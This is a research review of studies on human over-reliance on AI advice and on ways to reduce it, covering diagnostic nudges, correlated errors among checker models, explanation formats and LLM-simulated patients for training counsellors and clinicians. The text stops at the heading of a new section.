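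People seem to defer to a system mainly when it looks more competent than they feel on the question. They accept plausible mistakes from a system with a good reputation, especially if the advice would take long to check. They are less likely to defer when they hold a firm opinion or have recently seen the system fail. None of these factors reliably indicates whether the advice is right, which may be why the same person can accept bad advice and later reject good advice.

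### Who is more affected

Experience in the task seems to protect people from over-relying on AI. Rosbach and colleagues sorted the pathology experts into four bands, from under five years of experience to over 15. Each step up was associated with 0.06 less reliance on the 0-to-1 scale, a difference of about 0.18 between the least and most experienced. But this measure also counts reliance on good advice, and only two of the experts had under five years' experience. The mammogram experiment is more direct evidence, since wrong suggestions misled inexperienced radiologists much more than very experienced ones.

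The effect of knowing about AI is less clear. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, the same task the cadets later did. After advice from the AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answers about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more of both and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

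But these rates include switches to right answers as well as wrong ones. Few people were at the top of the scale, and only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly. Many participants were also poor at the task. The average score in the practice rounds was 2.65 out of five, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. People who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

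The cadets knew more about AI than the matched members of the public and followed less than half as much wrong advice, which seems to support training. They were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right against 52%. The difference in following wrong advice remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. Neither predicted who would follow wrong advice, so something else about the cadets may explain the difference. The public survey also dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, while the cadets took part in 2025.

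Being comfortable with technology did not protect the Greek teachers from over-reliance. The AI label clearly affected how far teachers corrected the harsh mark among those under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology. It had no detectable effect among their older, less qualified or less confident colleagues. Goulas and colleagues advise caution because the uncertainty ranges for some of these groups overlap. The results are a reason not to assume that an organisation's keenest AI users will be the best at checking its output, but they are too weak to show that those users are the worst.

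## What reduces over-reliance, and at what cost?

A hospital could end over-reliance by telling its doctors to ignore the model, but they would lose all its good advice too. To judge a milder measure, the hospital needs to know how much less often doctors follow wrong advice, and how much more often they reject right advice. If the model is right with probability *p*, the measure changes accuracy by

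(1 − *p*) × (fall in the over-reliance rate) − *p* × (rise in the under-reliance rate),

assuming that anyone who rejects a wrong answer then gets the case right. Suppose a warning lowers the over-reliance rate by 20 percentage points and raises the under-reliance rate by 5.

| Share of advice that is right | Errors avoided per 100 cases | Right answers lost per 100 cases | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
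| 50% | 10 | 2.5 | +7.5 |
| 80% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 95% | 1 | 4.75 | −3.75 |

The warning helps in an experiment where half the advice is wrong, but does harm when the model is right 95% of the time. A hospital might still want it if the errors it prevents are much more serious than the ones it causes.

### A traffic light for doctors

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which they could consult or ignore. All the physicians had some training in AI. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations.

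One group saw the recommendations alone, while the other also saw two cues. The first cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, meant to remind physicians that it makes mistakes. The second was a numerical rating of each recommendation with a red, orange or green light. According to the registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rated their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if their average rating was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green at 100%.

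Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the Lahore team's earlier trial of AI-trained physicians, planted errors had lowered a similar score by 14 points. The cues may have offset about half of that drop, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

The 7.6-point gain is an average over sound and faulty recommendations, so it doesn't show how much correct advice the physicians rejected. If the cues raised scores by 15.2 points on faulty recommendations and changed nothing on sound ones, they would add about 0.8 points with a model that is wrong 5% of the time. But a gain of 18.2 points on faulty recommendations and a loss of 3 on sound ones would also average 7.6. At the same error rate, those cues would lower scores by about 2 points.

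The trial also tested both cues together, so it can't show which one worked. Stating a high benchmark score could easily increase over-reliance, since a doctor who reads "95% accurate" may check the model's answers less carefully.

### When the checking models make the same mistake

The traffic light works only if the checking models detect the error. This was probably easier in the trial than it would be in practice, because the researchers wrote the errors rather than ChatGPT. When ChatGPT makes the error, one of the three ratings comes from GPT-5.1, the model that made it.

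Suppose the benchmark accuracy is 85%, and a wrong recommendation gets confidence ratings of 95% from GPT-5.1, 90% from Claude and 40% from Gemini. The average is 75%, so the light is red. If Gemini makes the same mistake and also gives 90%, the average rises to about 92% and the light turns orange. If all three are completely confident, the doctor sees a green light on a wrong diagnosis.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* gives a formula for how often this happens. If two checkers wrongly accept shares *a* and *b* of false claims, and *r* is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

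*ab* + *r* × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*)).

If two checkers each accepted 10% of false claims and their errors were independent, 1% of false claims would get past both. If their errors had a correlation of 0.25, about what the paper measured for the models' written answers, 3.25% would get past both.

Using checkers from different companies did little to stop them from accepting the same false claims. When the researchers judged claims from the models' internal activations, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the activations it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

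More accurate checkers also tend to share more of their remaining errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. The overlap was greater for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

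Adding more checkers soon stops helping. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies on whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to about two independent votes. By the same formula, three such models are equivalent to about 1.7. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people on sentences that are often ambiguous, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable disagreements.

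Shared errors matter more if doctors stop checking recommendations that have no warning. Suppose a model makes 50 errors, and a doctor catches 20 of them without a warning light. With the light, she catches 90% of the errors it flags and none of the others. She then catches more errors than before only if the light flags at least 23 of the 50. A hospital can find out whether the light flags enough errors only by testing it on errors the model has actually made.

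### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing can be used without knowing which answers are doubtful. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt hasty decisions. Buçinca and colleagues tested it on AI advice in 2021. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), it reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. In a workplace, staff may click through a screen they dislike.

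Ghosh and colleagues looked for a lighter version. They gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI tool produced a plan and a draft. Before deciding whether to accept the draft, one group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, a second had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, a third had to do both, and a fourth did neither.

Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without making the task more mentally demanding. Doing both exercises brought no clear benefit and may have been worse than doing one. Participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so a hospital that relied on staff preferences to choose a design might pick the less effective one. The experiment used ordinary office writing tasks, and people who answer the same question over a hundred cases may start giving stock answers.

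Another form of cognitive forcing makes people record their own answer before they see the advice. This can lead them to reject a lot of good advice. The West Point cadets, who answered first, followed little of the wrong advice but rejected nearly half of the right advice. No group of cadets saw the advice first, so the experiment can't show how much of this was due to answering first.

### Should the model's view come first or second?

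Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested the effect of order directly with 70 American clinicians. They used the same written cases as Goh's diagnostic trial and a version of GPT-4 instructed to work alongside a clinician. One group saw the model's analysis before giving their own. The other answered first, using their usual resources, then saw the model's analysis and could revise. Both groups also got a summary of where they and the model disagreed, with comments on each diagnosis.

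Clinicians who saw the model's view first scored 85%. Those who saw it second scored 75% before seeing it and 82% afterwards. The roughly 3-point difference in final scores could be due to chance (interval −1.7 to 7.6). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, seeing the model's view first raised scores by 8.9 points (1.1 to 16).

The trial is better evidence about the effect of good advice than about over-reliance, because the model alone scored about 87%. When a model is that accurate, giving its advice more influence will usually raise scores. The trial included no planted errors, so it can't show which order protects better against a bad recommendation. In the group that answered before seeing the model's advice, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after clinicians saw it and fell in 12. Some of these changes may come from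 taking a second look rather than from the advice.

The model's answers were also less independent when the clinician went first, because clinicians had given it their own answers along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, and 3% when the model went first. A doctor might mistake this overlap for an independent second opinion when the model has partly repeated her own answer. Running the model on the case alone and hiding its answer until the clinician has finished would prevent this.

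Other research gives some support to both orders. The Columbia article describes people deferring more to advice they saw before forming a view, which is a problem when the advice is wrong. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which early suggestions improved doctors' diagnoses and late ones helped little. The better order therefore probably depends on how often the model is right on local cases. If it is clearly more accurate than the staff, showing its advice first may be worth the risk.

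### Why explanations help in some cases and mislead in others

An explanation should help people spot a wrong answer, but it can also make that answer look well founded. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Two experiments show that the effect of an explanation depends heavily on its form and on what else people can check.

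Spitzer and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without a model. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's errors in the advice.

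Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with working without a model (interval 5.3 to 19.2). The single diagnosis raised it by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but either of those gains could be due to chance.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found no comparable benefit. The researchers asked 208 members of the public to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims, such as whether a windmill can ever produce as much energy as it takes to build. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the system's uncertainty, and a third saw no explanation. Everyone could open the two documents the system had used. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

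| Study | What people saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spitzer and colleagues | Diagnosis only | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Spitzer and colleagues | List of five diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |
| Warren and colleagues | No explanation | 73% | 36% |
| Warren and colleagues | Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% |
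| Warren and colleagues | Reasons for the uncertainty | 71% | 32% |

The radiology figures are ranges because the researchers separated sound explanations from faulty ones. The figures for the list measure how often radiologists gave the top diagnosis. In the fact-checking study, the differences between the three groups were not statistically significant.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise the model's mistakes. Their figures support this only in comparison with the list, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a bare diagnosis. They also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was faulty (94.0%) than when it was sound (90.8%), which would be unexpected if they were checking the steps.

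Much of the gain probably came from radiologists accepting more right advice, and from the advice being better. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The gain remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference in accuracy. But on the cases where all three forms of advice were equally good or bad, step-by-step reasoning made no significant difference.

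Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses also misleads doctors by looking complete, so they stop thinking of others. GPT-4's first choice was wrong more often in the list (35% of cases), and the wrong answers came from partly different cases, so the exact size of the difference in the table is uncertain.

Explanations may have changed so little in the fact-checking study because participants could compare the verdict with the evidence even without one. Of the participants who had no explanation, 83% opened all the evidence documents, compared with 55% to 57% in the two groups that had one. People can therefore rely on an explanation instead of checking the evidence, even when they find the explanation helpful.

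The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that an explanation reduces over-reliance only when it makes checking the answer much easier than redoing the task. A page reference does this for a statement in a case file. A fluent paragraph explaining why a diagnosis fits the symptoms may not, because a wrong diagnosis can also fit most of them.

### Marking the doubtful parts

A confidence display shows people which answers are most worth checking. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 120 Americans to choose between pairs of cars by their ratio of cargo space to length, using a search tool built on GPT-3. For some participants, the tool highlighted in red any measurement the model had given a probability of 50% or less. For others, it also highlighted the more probable measurements in green.

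On the third pair, the model often gave a wrong measurement. Without highlighting, 26% of people chose the right car, compared with 53% who saw red alone and 58% who saw both colours. Most of the improvement came from people searching again after seeing red. On the two easier pairs, accuracy was about the same in all three groups, so there was no sign that the highlighting made people reject good answers.

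The researchers deliberately chose an error that the model made with low confidence, so the red highlight appeared on the error. The experiment shows that people respond to a good warning, but not that a model will give one. The model's low confidence also meant little to users unless they could check the answer, which they could usually do here with a second search.

Models are sometimes confidently wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), GPT-4.1 answered a set of graduate-level science questions 50 times each. It gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 is an old model and the test was hard, but a display that rated its answers by consistency would have marked many wrong ones as safe.

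People may follow a confidence figure even if it is uninformative. Warren and colleagues balanced their claims so that the system was equally likely to be wrong whether its displayed certainty was high or low. Participants still used its verdict 62.6% of the time when certainty was high and 46.5% when it was low. In the car experiment, red alone did about as well as red and green, so a cautious designer could leave out the green to avoid vouching for answers that may be wrong.

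Where confidence scores are reliable, hiding low-confidence advice may be better than marking it. A researcher interviewed by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy described a chest X-ray study in which seeing an uncertain AI prediction made people less accurate than seeing none. However, hiding uncertain predictions also withholds some that are correct.

### Drawing attention to a problem or recommending an answer

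A system can also flag an important decision without recommending what to do. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Action vs. attention signals for human-ai collaboration*, compared the two approaches with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of them titled masters. In some games, a chess program showed the best move at critical moments. In others, it only flagged the moment as important, and in the rest it gave no help.

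Recommending a move at a critical moment improved that move, but players then made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the moves that followed. An alert alone helped less at the critical moment, but players also played better afterwards. Overall, both kinds of help were better than none. Expert players got over 70% of the benefit of a recommended move from the alert alone, while weaker players gained less from it.

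Poulidis and colleagues think the recommendations interrupted players' thinking and reduced their effort. Another possibility is that the best move led to positions the players did not understand. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, point out that a strong program recommends a move on the assumption that equally strong moves will follow, but a human player may not find those moves. A hospital could face the same problem if a model recommended a treatment that staff had little experience managing.

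The chess program's advice was almost always right, so this experiment didn't test whether people follow wrong advice. One advantage of an alert is that it can't lead anyone to a particular wrong answer. In Penda's clinics, the alert that prompted Njeri to listen to a baby's heart left the diagnosis to her and later to a specialist. But people may take the absence of an alert to mean that all is well, as Skitka's students did when they missed events their aid had not announced.

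### What to try first

Before adding any safeguard, an organisation should measure how often the model is wrong on the organisation's own cases, and how often staff follow wrong advice and reject correct advice. The measures below start with those that are cheap and seldom seem to make staff reject good advice.

1. Put the source next to each statement, so that checking takes one click, as in the bowel disease database. The evidence is moderate: 64% of Warren's participants opened both documents for every claim, but nobody worked without access to them, so the study can't show how much they reduced over-reliance. Monitor how often staff open the sources, and whether this falls over time.

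2. Mark doubtful statements in red and leave the rest unmarked. The evidence that people respond to such warnings is moderate, from the car and nudge experiments, but both used errors that the researchers had chosen or planted. Monitor what share of the model's real errors get a warning, and what share of its right answers do.

3. For serious decisions, ask for a short answer before showing the advice, unless the model is clearly more accurate than the staff. There is fair evidence that this reduces the advice's influence, but little that it improves decisions overall. Monitor how often people change a right answer to a wrong one, and the reverse. The recorded answers make this easy.

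4. For long drafts and plans, ask one question about the assumptions behind them. The evidence is weak for high-stakes work, since it comes mainly from one experiment on office writing. Monitor the time it takes and how many people give stock answers.

5. Where experts have time to think, try an alert in place of a recommendation. The evidence is weak outside chess. Monitor the problems that staff miss when no alert appears.

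Training alone is not enough to prevent over-reliance, since wrong advice still misled physicians in the Lahore team's earlier trial after 20 hours of training. Rewards and immediate feedback helped people reject wrong advice about puzzles, but in a hospital it may take months to find out whether a diagnosis was right.

An organisation can test any measure it chooses by planting known errors in routine work and correcting them before they affect anyone. It also needs to review a sample of the advice that staff rejected, or it will miss the cases where that advice was right. If staff catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate could be from about 46% to 73%, so a small department would need to combine several months of results before deciding whether a new safeguard had worked.

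## Can practice with simulated patients and clients train people for real decisions?

A model can also play the person a decision affects, so that a trainee can practise before meeting a real one. Medical schools have long hired actors, known as standardised patients, for this, and trainee counsellors play clients for each other. Actors are expensive, and classmates are not always available or convincing. A language model can be used at any hour and can repeat a conversation as often as the trainee likes, and no one is hurt if the trainee says something clumsy. But trainees must later work with real people without the model, so a simulator is only useful if the skill carries over.

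### How a simulator works

The designer starts with a case and a persona, which set out what has happened to the character and how they behave. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) describe CARE, a text-based trainer for counsellors. A family therapist based one of its simulated patients on her work with veterans. He is a 35-year-old in court-ordered therapy who wants to see his children again, but legal problems and his own parents are preventing this. Trainees see only a short description and have to find out the rest.

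Rules then control what the character reveals and when. Without them, a model tends to describe the character's symptoms like a textbook. CARE's patients are instructed to doubt encouragement, show little insight into their own problems and be reluctant to open up. *Evaluating an AI-Powered Patient Simulator for Communication Skills Training* (Wang, Duggal and colleagues, 2026) tested SimPatient, a simulator whose prompt describes the patient as "medically naïve and reluctant to volunteer information", so a student who forgets to ask about a symptom may never hear about it.

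Some designers want more control over the simulated patient than a prompt gives. *Effects of a Generative AI Virtual Patient on Serious Illness Communication Skills* (Haut, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes SOPHIE, an on-screen character playing a 60-year-old woman with incurable lung cancer. A program compares what the clinician says with patterns based on real conversations about serious illness. If it finds a match, it produces an emotion and a template for the reply, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model, turns the template into natural speech. If nothing matches, the model replies without a template.

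The simulator also needs a rubric, a list of the behaviours that count as doing well. SOPHIE's rubric covers responding to the patient's emotions, being explicit about the prognosis and involving the patient in decisions. After each conversation, trainees see what they did well, which opportunities they missed and how they might have phrased things. They also get counts of their open questions and hedging words. CARE's feedback comes from a second model, which its developers trained on counselling transcripts that experts had annotated. This model comments on each message only after the trainee has sent it, so trainees have to attempt their own reply first.

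### From police videos to a practice partner

Experts can write a few dozen cases by hand, but real records offer far more variety. In *DeEscalWild*, Hasan, Charu and colleagues (2026) used videos of real encounters to build simulated civilians for police officers learning to calm a confrontation. They collected about 5,000 videos from 23 sources on YouTube, TikTok and Facebook. A speech recognition program transcribed the videos, and a language model checked each transcript for 30 features, such as the presence of police, signs of escalation and irrelevant commentary. They then used fixed rules to select 1,500 encounters that involved police and enough conflict.

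Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash transcribed these recordings again and labelled the speakers for about $120 in total. The researchers removed preview clips and narration, and software replaced names and places with general labels. This left 285,887 turns of dialogue. The researchers used 1,350 encounters to train five small models to answer as the civilian, and kept 150 for testing. Each test case included a description of the situation, the civilian's motives and how tense the civilian was at the start.

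Training made the characters much less polite. When an officer ordered the driver out of the car, the original version of one model, playing the driver, replied that it was afraid it could not comply. The trained version refused angrily and demanded to know why the officer had stopped it. A police instructor and a crisis specialist, who did not know which model had written each reply, rated the trained version 4.28 out of 5 over 12 scenarios, compared with 3.90 for Gemini. The trained version also answered in 0.38 seconds, compared with 3.5 for Gemini, and is small enough to run on portable equipment such as a headset.

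The dataset captures how people talk under stress, but it probably overrepresents dramatic encounters, because people tend to post those online and the filter removed quieter ones. An officer who practised only on this material might come to expect resistance from everyone. The speaker labels also had an error rate of 6% to 8%, so the models may have learned some officers' lines as if civilians had said them.

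A useful practice partner must also react to what the trainee does, calming down when treated well and getting angrier when threatened. In the main test, the model playing the civilian received the real officer's words at every turn, so the test can't show how it would respond to an officer who handled things differently. Hasan and colleagues also ran whole conversations with a model playing the officer, and scored how often the civilian calmed down. A high score could mean that the civilian calms down too easily. The researchers have not tested whether officers learn anything from these models, and say nobody should treat them as validated for field training.

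### How simulated clients differ from people

*Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht, 2026) analyses 64 practice chats in which a student played the client and 74 in which a model did, using the same cases. The clients played by students used 59% of their sentences to explore and clarify their problems, compared with 45% for the simulated clients. The simulated clients disclosed their problems sooner and spent more of the conversation on solutions (18% against 11%).

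Trainees also used more of their sentences to steer the conversation with human clients (23%) than with simulated ones (12%). Those who practise only with a cooperative model may get too little practice at keeping a rambling conversation on track. The simulated clients ran on Mixtral 8x7B, which is now old, and a newer model might follow instructions to hold back more reliably. The human clients were students acting a part, so the comparison doesn't show how they or the simulated clients differ from people in real distress.

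CARE's simulated patients had the opposite fault of being too resistant. One participant complained that the patient politely refused every suggestion, when most real people would eventually agree just to end the discussion. About 95% of participants still rated the patients as authentic, but this is weak evidence of realism because the participants had less than a year's counselling experience and many had probably met few real clients.

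A model playing a client can also drop out of its role, which leaves it not much use for practice. Rudolph, Engert and Albrecht (2026), in *Evaluating Role-Consistency in LLMs for Counselor Training*, built a set of 164 test cases to check for this. Some ask the client about personal details that the persona doesn't specify, and others repeat an earlier question in new words to see whether the answer changes. There are also 54 unexpected messages, in which the counsellor is rude, gives unethical advice or asks what the longest river in the world is. A model playing a worried mother, for example, might answer the river question as a helpful assistant would.

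*Controlled Yet Natural* (Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman, 2025) describes a training simulator for a child helpline that limits this risk by separating the character's decisions from its wording. The simulator plays Lilo, a nine-year-old who is being bullied at school. A set of rules tracks what Lilo believes and wants. If the trainee asks how the bullying feels, the rules increase Lilo's trust in the trainee and select a suitable type of reply, which a language model puts into words. If the trainee rushes to solutions without building rapport, Lilo may leave the chat. When a message fits none of the rules, the model has to improvise, so the character can still drift.

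In an experiment with 37 adults recruited online from the general public, participants found this version more believable than one that used only rules and prewritten replies. The experiment didn't measure whether they became better at counselling.

### Do trainees perform better afterwards?

Studies can measure whether trainees enjoy a simulator, feel more confident after using it, score better in another simulation, or do better with real people. Training is meant to improve work with real people, and success on the other three measures doesn't guarantee that. Wang and colleagues cite a review of 11 studies of AI patients, most of which measured only satisfaction or self-assessed skill.

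The SOPHIE trial went further and measured performance with human actors. Haut and colleagues randomly assigned 51 students and clinicians to spend 30 minutes either training with SOPHIE or reading about the same skills. Before and after, each participant talked to an actor playing a cancer patient. The actor rated each conversation, as did four others who watched the recordings without knowing who had trained with SOPHIE or which conversation came first.

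On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose from 0.52 to 0.67 with SOPHIE and from 0.59 to 0.65 with reading. The extra gain of 0.09 (95% interval 0.04 to 0.14) is large relative to the differences between participants. But the SOPHIE group started lower and finished only 0.02 ahead, so part of the extra gain may have occurred because low first scores tend to rise on a second test. An analysis that adjusted for starting scores would normally estimate a benefit between 0.02 and 0.09.

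An earlier version of the paper, *AI Standardized Patient Improves Human Conversations in Advanced Cancer Care* (2025), checked this for involving the patient in decisions, the skill on which the groups differed most at the start. Among participants with similar starting scores, the SOPHIE group still gained more (0.16 against 0.08). The training therefore seems likely to help, though perhaps by less than the headline figure. The second conversation took place on the same day as the training, so the trial can't show whether the benefit lasts. It also can't show whether SOPHIE is better than practising with a classmate.

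*Artificial intelligence based clinical exam training* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a larger trial by Lavigne and colleagues with 251 fourth-year medical students. (The abstract in InterNICHE's *Studies Database* gives 247, and dates the trial to the winter of 2023–24.) All the students had two and a half months to prepare for a clinical examination, and half could also practise on 16 text-based cases, with scores and comments from GPT-4. Faculty examiners, who did not know which students had the simulator, then marked everyone at two eight-minute stations.

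The median score was 11.4 out of 20 with the simulator and 10.7 without it, a small but statistically significant difference. Scores did not differ at a third station on examining the ear, which conversation practice should not affect, so it is more likely that the simulator caused the gain. Some students in the control group may have used AI tools on their own, which would make the measured gain smaller than the simulator's true effect.

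Two smaller trials found no clear benefit. Wang and colleagues gave 22 of 50 British students access to SimPatient for three months before an examination. Their scores rose by 11 points from the previous year's examination, compared with 6 for the others, but the interval for the difference runs from about −14 to 22. In *AI-Supported Adaptive Simulation for Diagnostic Disclosure in Medical Students*, Jay-Jímenez, Martínez-Islas and colleagues (2026) had Mexican students practise disclosing a diabetes diagnosis to a patient played by ChatGPT 5.2, who became more distressed or resistant over ten levels. In a test with human actors, these students gained about 7 points more than students who had only watched a lecture (interval −2 to 17). The trial lost 29 of its 80 participants before the final test.

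Both results are compatible with either a useful benefit or none. In these two trials and in Lavigne's, the students with the simulator could also practise more than the others, so any gain may come from the extra practice rather than from the simulator itself. The SOPHIE trial, by contrast, gave both groups the same amount of time.

### Practice without feedback

Louie and colleagues tested whether practice is enough without feedback. In a 75-minute session, 94 novice counsellors chatted with one simulated patient, practised with a second for 20 minutes, and then chatted with a third. Half could read CARE's feedback while practising. A program scored the first and last chats by the share of messages that showed each skill.

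| Share of messages with | Change after practice alone | Change after practice with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 points | +5.4 points |
| Good reflection of what the client said | +1.4 points | +3.7 points |
| Good questions | +2.4 points | +6.6 points |
| Poor suggestions | −5.9 points | −5.5 points |

The only statistically significant difference between the two groups was the 15-point difference in empathy. Trainees who practised without feedback also became more confident in their listening and questioning, although their empathy scores fell. Across both groups, the weakest performers overestimated themselves most.

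Louie and colleagues think the simulated patients themselves taught this behaviour. The patients resisted advice, so both groups gave less bad advice. But they reacted much the same whether or not the trainee showed empathy, so trainees without feedback had no reason to keep showing it. The last patient was also less forthcoming about feelings, which may explain some of the decline in empathy. It doesn't explain the difference between the groups, since everyone met the same patients. All participants used the simulator, so the study can't show whether practice alone is worse than no practice.

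### Learning to please the scorer

The program that scored the chats was trained on the same annotated transcripts as the model that gave feedback. Trainees could therefore score well by picking up phrasing that the feedback encouraged, without becoming better counsellors. The program matched the experts' judgement of empathy about 81% of the time, so it could also give high scores to phrases that an expert would not rate highly.

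If a scorer counts a message as empathetic whenever it names a feeling, a trainee could raise her score from 30% to 80% by beginning most messages with "It sounds like you feel". A real client would probably soon find this irritating. One CARE user doubted that repeating the client's feelings so often was realistic, and another worried about turning into a "generic text counselor".

The feedback could do more serious harm than making conversation stilted. One participant with experience of addiction work objected that it kept recommending empathy when the client's children might be at risk, and said they would call child protection. SOPHIE's count of hedging words could cause a similar problem if clinicians learned to avoid "perhaps" even when the prognosis was uncertain.

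In the SOPHIE trial, human examiners marked the trainees without using the simulator's scores, so trainees could not succeed just by satisfying the software. This safeguard was only partial, because the examiners looked for the same three skills that SOPHIE taught. Borg (2026) also found a benefit with a human examiner, a rheumatologist who did not know which students had received AI-generated feedback. In a consultation with an actor, students who had received the feedback scored 7.39 out of 10, compared with 6.68 for the comparison group. This makes it less likely that the benefit of feedback in the CARE study was entirely a product of its scoring program.

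### The cost compared with actors

*Web-Based AI-Driven Virtual Patient Simulator Versus Actor-Based Simulation* (Tyrrell, 2025) compared a voice simulator called SimConverse with actors in a study that enrolled 396 British medical students. Each student was due to do a session with each, in random order. In the actor session, students in groups of five or six took turns interviewing a patient and received comments from a clinician, the actor and each other. In the SimConverse session, students worked alone with three simulated patients and could interview each up to three times.

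The actor session cost £61.75 per student and the simulator £33.48, excluding the cost of developing either. The simulator's price covered nine interviews, or £3.72 each, whereas each student interviewed an actor only once. Comparing the cost per interview overstates the simulator's advantage, because students in the actor session also learned from watching five other interviews and hearing a clinician's comments. Only 69% of students completed the six simulated interviews they were supposed to.

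Students were more satisfied with actors and rated their own improvement higher with them. But the study did not measure performance, so it can't show which method gives more skill for the same money. In a trial cited by Wang and colleagues, students who practised with a GPT-based patient scored 86.8 in an examination, compared with 73.6 for those who did conventional role play. That trial had only 56 students, and role play between classmates is a weaker alternative than practice with a trained actor while a clinician watches.

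A school could use the simulator for routine practice, such as taking a history, and save the actors for conversations that depend on tone and body language. SOPHIE works from a transcript of the trainee's words, so it misses a flat voice or a glance at the clock.

### From simulations to real people

None of these trials followed trainees into their work with real patients or clients. The table shows what they measured instead.

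| Study | Liked it | Felt more capable | Scored better in a simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haut and colleagues | Feedback 4.7 out of 5, realism 3.4 | Yes: 4.31 out of 5, against 3.83 after reading | Yes, with human actors |
| Lavigne's trial, in Cheng | Most found it realistic | Yes: readiness 3 out of 5, against 2 | Slightly, in a faculty-marked examination |
| Louie and colleagues | 76% found the feedback helpful | Feedback made no clear difference | Feedback helped empathy, with a simulated patient |
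| Wang and colleagues | 7.6 out of 10 | Not measured for communication | No clear difference |
| Tyrrell | 8.1 out of 10, against 9.2 for actors | Yes, by 1.1 points, against 1.5 with actors | Not measured |

Of these measures, scores from sessions with human actors come closest to real work, because the trainee has to use the skill with someone new who can react to tone and hesitation. But trainees know that the actor isn't dying and that someone is marking them. A clinician may also explain a prognosis well in a quiet half-hour session but badly at the end of a long shift.

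Crisis Text Line, an American service whose volunteers counsel people by text message, shows how researchers could measure performance with real people. The service assigns people to counsellors at random, so differences in results should come from the counsellors rather than the difficulty of their cases. Nguyen, Olson and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting from Downturns*, used a language model to rate from 1 to 5 how well each conversation ended, based on signs such as whether the person seemed calmer or had left abruptly. The model's ratings matched human judgement 94% of the time.

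Nguyen and colleagues compared the first 50 and latest 50 conversations of counsellors who had held at least 125. On average the counsellors improved, but 36% did not improve at all, despite months of practice with real people. They had received little supervision or feedback. This fits Louie's finding that practice needs feedback, although Nguyen and colleagues did not test feedback or a simulator.

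A service like this could give half its new volunteers a simulator with feedback and half the usual training, then compare how their first 50 real conversations end. The volunteers should not see the program that rates those conversations, or they might learn to score well on it without helping clients more, as they might with the simulator. The researchers would also need to follow up some of the clients, since a person can seem calmer at the end of a chat and still be in danger the next day.

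## Does working with a model weaken the skill needed to catch its errors?

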